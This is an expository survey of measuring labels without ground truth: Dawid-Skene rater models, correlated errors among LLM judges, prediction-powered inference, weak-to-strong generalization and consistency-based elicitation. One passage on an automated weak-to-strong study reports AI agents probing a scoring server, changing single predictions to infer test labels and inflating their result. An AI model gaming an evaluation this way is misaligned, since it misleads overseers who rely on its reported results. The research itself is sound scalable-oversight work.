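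- Ana and Ben: $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$
- Ana and Cara: $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$
- Ben and Cara: $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$

To work backwards, double each accuracy and subtract 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Call the result $a$. Do the same to each agreement rate and call it $c$. A little algebra shows that $c_{AB} = a_A a_B$, and likewise for the other pairs. The three values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

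$$a_A^2 = \frac{c_{AB}\,c_{AC}}{c_{BC}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

Ana's $a$ is therefore 0.8, and her accuracy is 90%. The same step gives an $a^2$ of 0.36 for Ben and 0.16 for Cara, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

The square root can be positive or negative, and raters who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other as often as raters who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so we have to assume that the raters are better than guessing on the whole. The estimates are also sensitive to chance. If Ben and Cara happened to agree on 60% of the questions instead of 62%, Ana's estimated accuracy would rise to 94%, and deviations of that size are common with 1,000 questions.

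Once we have the accuracies, we can weigh conflicting answers. If Ben and Cara say "yes" and Ana says "no", the odds are $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.1$ to $0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.9$, or 56 to 54 in favour of "yes". A majority vote is right 90.2% of the time, hardly more often than Ana alone (90%). When all three agree, they are right 98.8% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's model also handles more categories and raters whose accuracy differs between classes. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give a modern version. Each class $k$ has a prevalence $\pi_k$, and each rater $j$ has an error matrix whose entry $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the chance of answering $l$ when the truth is $k$. For the radiologist who caught 98% of the neurodegenerative cases but cleared only 48% of the other patients, the rows would be (0.98, 0.02) and (0.52, 0.48). The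 usual method of fitting the model, called EM, alternates between guessing the answers and grading the raters:

1. Start with a guess at every item's class, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the prevalences and each rater's error matrix.
3. Use those to recalculate the probability of each class for each item, which is proportional to $\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$, where $y_j$ is rater $j$'s answer.
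4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now with probabilities in place of firm guesses, until the numbers settle.

EM often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which Pullin and colleagues consider implausible, so their software starts from a mild assumption that raters are fairly accurate.

### When raters share their errors

Now suppose Ben copies all his answers from Ana. They agree 100% of the time, and each agrees with Cara 66% of the time. The formula gives $a_A^2 = 1 \times 0.32 / 0.32 = 1$, so Ana and Ben are both estimated to be 100% accurate, although both are wrong on 10% of the questions. Cara's estimate falls from 70% to 66%, because the calculation counts all her disagreements with the other two as her mistakes.

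The premise that failed is conditional independence. As Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, write it, for raters $f_1, \dots, f_m$ and ground truth $Y$:

$$\Pr(f_1 = a_1, \dots, f_m = a_m \mid Y) = \prod_{i} \Pr(f_i = a_i \mid Y).$$

In words, once we know the true answer to a question, knowing one rater's answer doesn't help us predict another's. Raters can violate this assumption even if they have never met. For example, suppose three raters are always right on the easy half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each is 80% accurate overall. Any two of them agree on 76% of the questions, whereas equally accurate raters with independent errors would agree on 68%, so the formula overestimates their accuracy at 86%.

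Three raters aren't enough to reveal the problem, because their three agreement rates are only just enough to determine their three accuracies. Adding a fourth rater, Dev, who is right 75% of the time, makes a check possible. If all four err independently, the products $c_{AB}c_{CD}$, $c_{AC}c_{BD}$ and $c_{AD}c_{BC}$ must be equal, and here each is 0.096. If Ben copies Ana, they become 0.2, 0.128 and 0.128. The differing first product points to either Ana and Ben or Cara and Dev as the pair with related errors, and further raters could settle which. Jaffe and colleagues use comparisons of this kind to sort many raters into groups with related errors, without any true labels.

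But raters can pass this check even when their errors aren't independent. If Ana, Ben and Cara all give identical answers, the three products are equal again, at 0.4. More generally, suppose every rater learned from the same mistaken textbook and departs from it independently. Their answers then follow the same pattern as those of independent raters, with the textbook's answer in place of the truth. We can't distinguish the two situations from agreement alone, so the estimated accuracy may measure how well raters reproduce a shared mistake.

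We can rule this out only by getting some true answers from outside the group and checking whether raters fail on the same items. Current users of the method often include such a set. For example, *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set of labelled video clips, uses a trusted subset to calibrate the starting point of the Dawid-Skene calculation.

### Programs and language models as raters

Raters can be rules as well as people. In 2016 Ratner and colleagues proposed data programming, in which someone writes many short, fallible labelling rules instead of labelling examples by hand. Their software, Snorkel, estimated how reliable the rules were from how often they agreed, and combined their votes into training labels. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an analyst looking for television interviews with the US senator Bernie Sanders. One rule might look for his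 name in the captions and another might use face recognition, and either can abstain. The paper replaced the slow iterative fitting with the three-rater formula, making estimation 170 times faster on average for simple sets of rules. The user normally had to specify which rules depended on each other.

Today the rater is often a language model. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use model judges' verdicts to compare models, filter synthetic data and supply rewards in training. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers often prefer fine-tuned judges to prompted general-purpose models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most evaluation pipelines still either treat the verdicts as ground truth or apply rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times.

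Some researchers apply Dawid and Skene's model to language models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine the labels from two language models, starting from 400 human labels. The human labels are essential because two raters' answers alone don't determine how accurate each rater is. The calculation still assumes that the two models make errors independently, which recent evidence makes hard to believe.

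Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of this pattern may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would look like errors that all the good models share.

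Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

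independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors, and restricting the panel to one judge per developer didn't lower it. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the items, slightly worse than a simple majority, and on three other datasets it gained at most 0.8 points.

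People disagree a lot about many of these sentence pairs, so an answer marked "wrong" is sometimes one that a large minority of people would give. This disagreement can't fully explain the result, because the nine judges were again worth only 2.0 votes on 1,000 comparisons of two answers with a definite correct choice. On those comparisons, the panel scored 92.7%, while its best member scored 95.5%. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models gives little reason to expect less overlap.

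Even a single judge distorts comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because they mark shared mistakes as correct, and underrate stronger ones. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and marks models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers as wrong, so it gives A 95 points and B 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

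### Correcting many model labels with a few true ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the cheap verdicts but measures their bias on a small sample. Suppose a judge model marks 10,000 of a chatbot's answers and passes 80% of them. Experts and the judge both mark another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source. The experts pass 70% of these and the judge 78%, so the judge is 8 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 72%. In symbols, with $\tilde s$ for the judge's mark (1 or 0), $s$ for the expert's, $N$ answers that only the judge marked and $n$ that both did:

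$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde s_j).$$

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the second term removes the judge's bias. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. Suppose that, among the 200 answers marked by both the judge and the experts, the judge passed 20 that the experts failed and failed 4 that the experts passed. The 95% margin of error is then 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 from the experts' marks alone. Experts alone would have to mark about 360 answers to get a margin of 4.7 points.

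A refinement multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \text{expert average} + \lambda\,(\text{judge average on the } N - \text{judge average on the } n).$$

The best weight here is about 0.77. It gives an estimate of 71.5% and makes the 200 expert marks as informative as about 390 would be without the judge. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero and the estimate is just the experts' average.

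The same correction works in training. In *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) add the loss on pseudo-labelled inputs to the ordinary loss, then subtract the loss on the labelled inputs computed with the same model's pseudo-labels instead of the true labels. If that model labels vans as cars, the error enters both pseudo-label terms and cancels on average. Their method, which adjusts $\lambda$ during training, beat ordinary pseudo-labelling in tests where the pseudo-labelling model did badly on one subgroup.

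### Why a judge can at best halve the true labels

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many expert labels such corrections can save. No unbiased method can beat the weighted version above, which makes $n$ expert labels worth at most $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks. They also proved that if the judge's marks are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. In that case the judge can at best double the effective number of expert labels, however many answers it marks.

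A short calculation shows where the one half comes from. Let $e$ be the share of the model's answers that are wrong and $f$ the share that the judge marks wrong. Let $R$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, and $P$ the share of its "wrong" marks that are justified. Then

$$\rho^2 = \frac{R-f}{1-f}\times\frac{P-e}{1-e}.$$

The judge makes two kinds of mistake, missed errors and false alarms. If it makes at least as many mistakes as the model, its false alarms must be at least as numerous as the errors it catches, so $P$ is at most one half. The second fraction then can't exceed one half either. The first can't exceed 1, because $R$ can't. (This covers judges whose marks correlate positively with the truth. The rare negative case needs a separate argument.)

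For example, a new model answers 90% of questions correctly. The judge marks 12% of its answers wrong, and 5 of those 12 percentage points are real errors. The judge's marks are right 88% of the time, but $\rho^2$ is only 0.15, so adding them makes 100 expert labels worth at most 118. The judge in the chatbot example was also right 88% of the time, but it nearly doubled the value of the expert labels because the chatbot made more mistakes for it to find. The agreement rates usually reported for judges are therefore a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save.

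In Dorner and colleagues' tests on two standard benchmarks, the gain was below two, and often well below, except when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes/no marks raised the gain somewhat, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better.

The proof assumes that the experts mark a uniformly random sample. Dorner and colleagues also tried stratified sampling, which divides the questions into groups and samples from each. For the strongest models, adding a judge to stratified sampling still rarely more than doubled the value of the expert labels. A larger gain requires a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes half as many, the maximum gain rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Such a judge is realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where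 there are enough data to train a specialised judge. The limit also applies to human raters who are less accurate than the model they assess. It concerns only measurement, so a model trained on a weaker judge's labels may still become more accurate than the judge.

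## Teachers weaker than the student

A model trained on a less accurate model's labels can become more accurate than those labels, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. The student is usually a large pretrained model, and its teacher, the weak supervisor, is usually a smaller model trained on correct labels. The teacher labels new inputs, and the student trains on those labels alone.

A teacher's errors follow patterns, unlike random label noise. For example, a small model might call a film review negative whenever it contains the word "not", and a capable student could easily learn that rule too. In ordinary distillation, the teacher is the stronger model and developers want a small copy that costs less to run, but a student that perfectly copies a weaker teacher is no better than that teacher.

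### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the usual measure, performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 72% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

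The ratio doesn't show the size of the gain. Accuracies of 60%, 61.2% and 62% also give 0.6, although 1.2 points is well within the margin of error for a test of 1,000 questions. The ratio also doesn't show whether the weak labels helped at all. If the strong model could already answer 75% of the questions when prompted, before any training on the weak labels, then training lowered its accuracy by three points, and PGR is still 0.6. Some of Burns and colleagues' chess students did worse than the same models without the extra training.

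PGR also doesn't show which mistakes the student copied. If a teacher answers 60 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and its student answers 72 correctly, the student might have kept 57 of the teacher's 60 correct answers and fixed 15 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 25 of the student's 28 mistakes would be the teacher's.

### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, first released their results in 2023. They used models from the GPT-4 family that had been through pretraining only, and whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. For each pair of models, they took four steps:

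1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels.
2. Let it label inputs that it hasn't trained on.
3. Fine-tune the large model on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
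| 22 yes/no language datasets (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | Above 0.2 even across the widest gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles (name the best move) | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Bootstrapping: each model teaches a slightly larger one |
| Reward modelling (predict which chatbot reply people prefer) | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Further pretraining on the conversations without the ratings, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

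The weak result on reward modelling is the most worrying in practice, because developers use reward models to train chatbots.

The confidence loss mixes the teacher's label with the student's own answer. If $f_w$ is the teacher's probability of "yes" and $\hat f$ is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1, the student trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat f,$$

where $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students during the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student up towards 0.7. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.25 × 0.7, or 0.175, so the student keeps its "no".

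This raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but it slightly hurt smaller students. It also uses some outside knowledge, because the rounding always turns half of each batch into "yes", and about half of the true answers in these datasets are "yes". The method is a form of self-training, so it carries the same risk of confirmation bias.

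### What later experiments changed

*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that the gap between weakly supervised students and models trained on correct labels persisted for years. In 2026, AI agents nearly closed it for one pair of small models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the main task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97.

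One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, resembles Dawid and Skene's way of estimating raters' accuracy without known correct answers. It treats the teacher as a rater whose unknown error rates vary with the input. As a second source of judgments, it prompts the untrained student with the same question in several wordings and with the two replies in both orders. It then estimates when the teacher errs, computes corrected label probabilities, trains the student on them, and repeats the correction with the improved student. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, trains only on the half of the examples whose weak labels are most consistent with which examples the student treats as similar.

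The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked and use each score to design the next attempt, which removes the usual guarantee for test scores. Some changed one prediction at a time to infer the correct label from the change in score. Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code for the best method, after the researchers tuned its settings for each task. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried the rater-style method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect the cause was their simple way of asking the model for its opinion.

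Labels from a weak model can also compete with human labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from 30% of a set of human preferences, then labelled the rest for students with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Across four subjects, from baking to philosophy, students trained on its labels, with each label weighted by the model's confidence, averaged 56.6%, against 53.9% for students trained on human labels. But the scores came from another preference model, whose judgments may match the small model's more closely than people's do.

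Other recent work uses no labels. According to *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), directly imitating a weaker model damages abilities the student already has. The paper instead proposes taking the difference between two weak models, one better than the other at the target skill, and applying it to the student's base model.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak model to critique a strong model's answers, which the strong model then revises. On 60 competition mathematics problems, this raised the strong model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems, although the critic alone managed only 40%. On a test of following instructions, the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 78% to 91%. However, it also rose to 88% with critiques chosen because they had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so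 much of the gain seems to come from the chance to revise. The training method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, so it still needs an answer key.

### Why a student can be right where its teacher is wrong

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the student mostly knows the task already. Pretraining has taught it to represent, say, whether a review is favourable, so the weak labels only have to indicate that it should report this concept. The teacher's mistakes come from its own limitations and may not match anything simple in the student's representations. If they don't, a student with limited training learns the concept before the mistakes.

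Two findings from Burns and colleagues support this. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to memorise them. Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the true concept easier to read from the student's internal activations. Simple linear classifiers trained on those activations with correct labels were right 72% of the time before any fine-tuning and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels.

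The argument doesn't require that the student be unable to represent the teacher's mistakes. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study linear classifiers that fit all their training labels exactly. The true label depends on a single direction among very many. The student's features include all of the teacher's, so it could copy the teacher perfectly, but the true direction stands out more in the student's features. On a new input, the student's score is proportional to $\lambda x + g$, where $x$ is the true signal and $g$ is independent noise of the same size, and its accuracy is

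$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\lambda.$$

The student is right 53% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 97% with $\lambda = 10$. The teacher's errors are spread over many directions, most of which have little weight in the student's features, while the small correct part of every label points in the same direction, so many weak labels together produce a large $\lambda$. Wu and Sahai prove that as the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy can tend to 50% while the student's tends to 100%. With too few weak labels, the student's accuracy also tends to 50%. A student whose features are no better than the teacher's gains nothing in this setting.

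*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three ways a student can outperform its teacher. The first requires no special knowledge. Suppose the true coefficients of a linear model have a squared length of 1, and the teacher's estimate adds random error that also has a squared length of 1. A student with plenty of weak labels and a penalty on large coefficients might learn the teacher's coefficients shrunk by half. Losing half the signal adds 0.25 to the student's squared error, and keeping half the noise adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5 compared with the teacher's 1. Moniri and Hassani prove that a student of this kind can do better than the teacher only if the teacher's own penalty was weaker than optimal.

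In the second case, pretraining has given the student features that point towards the right answer, and the student can beat even a teacher trained with the best possible penalty. In the third, the task combines an easy skill and a hard one. Moniri and Hassani's example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires vocabulary and grammar as well as reasoning. The teacher has learned only the language. The student can already reason and learns the language from the teacher, provided the training is brief, because too much training would erase its ability to reason.

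*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows theoretically that a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher can still do better, because it has too few labels to reproduce the teacher's errors in full. Repeated self-training removes noise in the same way. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that a student's error can shrink as the square of its teacher's, so that when the teacher's error falls to a tenth, the student's falls to a hundredth. For other targets and training times, the improvement is smaller or absent.

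*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) separates two sources of teacher error. Some errors are random and would have been different if the teacher had trained on another sample. A student can filter these out. Other errors come from what the teacher is unable to represent. The student can't recover that knowledge from weak labels, and fitting the labels can even make it discard something it could have learned. The missing knowledge has to come from pretraining, as in the language example.

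### When the student learns the mistakes too

A student that is strong enough to represent the right concept can usually represent the teacher's mistakes too. With unlimited weak labels and unlimited training, the best fit to those labels is a perfect copy of the teacher, with a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues saw the student begin to imitate the teacher's errors within a single pass through the data. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on reward modelling rose and then fell. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and about 0.15 on the language datasets, but they could find that point only by using correct labels. Wu and Sahai also expect imitation when weak labels are plentiful and the teacher's errors lie along a direction that is moderately prominent in the student's features.

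The outcome therefore depends on which errors the student can easily express. In Burns and colleagues' first tests with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. A small model's quirks may be hard for a large model to copy. But if a teacher labels every delivery van a car, any good student can easily copy the mistake, because it already has the concept of a van. A more capable student would presumably copy such errors more faithfully.

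The student can also end up below its teacher. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 55%, PGR is −0.25. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that students often did worse than their teachers when the data changed. One plausible cause is that a shift makes the teacher's errors more uniform. A teacher trained on one hospital's scans might make scattered mistakes there but confidently misread every scan from another hospital's machine in the same way.

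Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models as teachers and learns how much weight to give each while it trains the student. On shifted data it outperformed the alternatives by more than 30%, and it gave more weight to the more accurate teachers. It should help less when all the teachers make the same mistake.

### Training on easy cases to reach hard ones

A supervisor who can't label hard cases reliably could label only the easy ones and hope that the student generalizes to the hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. The labels are correct, unlike a weak teacher's, but the training examples come from a different distribution than the hard cases.

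Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, fine-tuning models on up to 50,000 easy puzzles and testing them on hard ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

Later studies disagree. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, cite work from 2024 in which training on easy questions was almost as good as training on hard ones, and work from 2025 in which the hardest examples were best. For their own test, they estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models. In their formula, a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

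$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. Kordi and colleagues sorted six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Most of the gains were at neighbouring levels. Far from the training level, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning.

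This doesn't rule out learning from what people find easy. Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty for models has little to do with most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. Questions easy for people will therefore include many that are hard for models, which may explain why earlier studies that relied on human judgements found better transfer. Those studies are in this respect closer to the practical problem, because a human supervisor is limited by what people find hard.

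The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easier versions of a task improved results on harder versions with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best.

### How well a weak model stands in for a person

Most of this research uses the weak model as a substitute for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues give two reasons the results may look too good. First, language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than the students in these experiments imitated the mistakes of small models, whose outputs they had never learned to predict. Second, the pretraining data probably contained questions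 much like the test tasks, at least indirectly, but it won't contain superhuman knowledge.

They tested the second worry with images. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a linear classifier on top of DINO, a model pretrained on images without labels. PGR was still between about 0.4 and 0.6, so the effect doesn't depend on having seen the answers in pretraining. They had no comparable test for the first worry, which seems more serious because simple and widespread human misconceptions are the kind of error a strong student could copy.

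People can also do things that a labelling model doesn't, such as decline to answer or explain their doubts, so in some respects the experiments may be too pessimistic. But the experimenters had correct labels, which they could use to compute PGR and choose between methods. Burns and colleagues limited this advantage by setting aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets while they developed their methods, whereas the Claude agents depended on the score throughout. People supervising a system on questions they can't answer would have no such score, so they would have to choose a method using questions they can check and hope it also works on the rest. The agents' rater-style method didn't carry over even from a small model to a large one on the same kind of task.

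## Labels inferred from consistency alone

A developer can also train a pretrained language model on a task using only the questions, without any labels, not even labels from a weaker teacher. A program searches for the set of answers that fit together best according to the model, and the model then trains on those answers as if they were correct. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation because the aim is to bring out something the model learned in pretraining.

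The method assumes that the model already represents the relevant concept, such as whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and that the true labelling is the most coherent of all possible labellings. Weak-to-strong generalization needs only the first assumption, because a teacher's labels indicate which concept the developer wants. This method has to rely on the wording of the prompt and the search for coherence instead.

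### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its internal activations.
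3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word no longer separates the two groups.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give each text a probability of being true.

If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts, the loss for one question is

$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

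The first term favours probabilities that add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. But swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the CCS loss almost unchanged, so the loss can't be used to determine which group of statements is true. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy for the better of the two assignments, which can only be identified with correct labels.

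Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss can't single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. It gives the "Yes" text a 1 and the "No" text a 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. In practice, the probes found whatever was most prominent in the activations. When the researchers added a sentence to each film review giving a fictional Alice's opinion, chosen at random, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues gave a 70% probability that consistency-based methods in general won't be directly helpful for finding out what a model knows.

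### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement: the labels must also predict one another. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labelled examples $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

The sum is the mutual predictability. For each example, the program puts all the other labelled examples into the model's prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to the label $y_i$ for input $x_i$. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both marked correct. Each contradictory pair counts twice, once in each order. The weight $\alpha$ is usually between 20 and 50.

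Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. With $\alpha = 50$ and made-up probabilities, four of the sixteen possible labellings might score as follows:

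| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | α × mutual predictability | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.96 | −8.2 | 4 | −12.2 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |

Marking everything true is the most predictable pattern, and only the penalty for contradictions rules it out. The third labelling reverses the first and is just as logically consistent. It scores lower because a model pretrained on human writing gives a lower probability to a pattern in which lying and cheating are the harmless options. CCS has no comparable way to choose between a labelling and its reverse.

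A real dataset of 2,560 examples has far too many labellings to check, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferably one that is logically connected to those already labelled. It may already have a label, which allows later steps to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the others.
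4. If this causes a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the best-scoring pair.
5. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$, keep it with a probability that falls as the search goes on, so that the search doesn't get stuck early.

With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers $U$ by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. After the search, the developer fine-tunes the model on the labels.

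### Results without labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models on three main tasks. GSM8K verification asks whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct, TruthfulQA asks whether an answer is true or a common misconception, and Alpaca asks which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. These are the accuracies after fine-tuning, with CCS for comparison:

| Training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
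|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Dataset's own labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| CCS probe | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

Each training label in Alpaca came from one person, while each test answer was the majority view of four people. ICM's lead on Alpaca means it predicted the majority view better than training on individual opinions did.

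Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, ICM identified the man's post 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues then used a faster version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

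ICM can't recover a labeling rule if nothing points the model to it. Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

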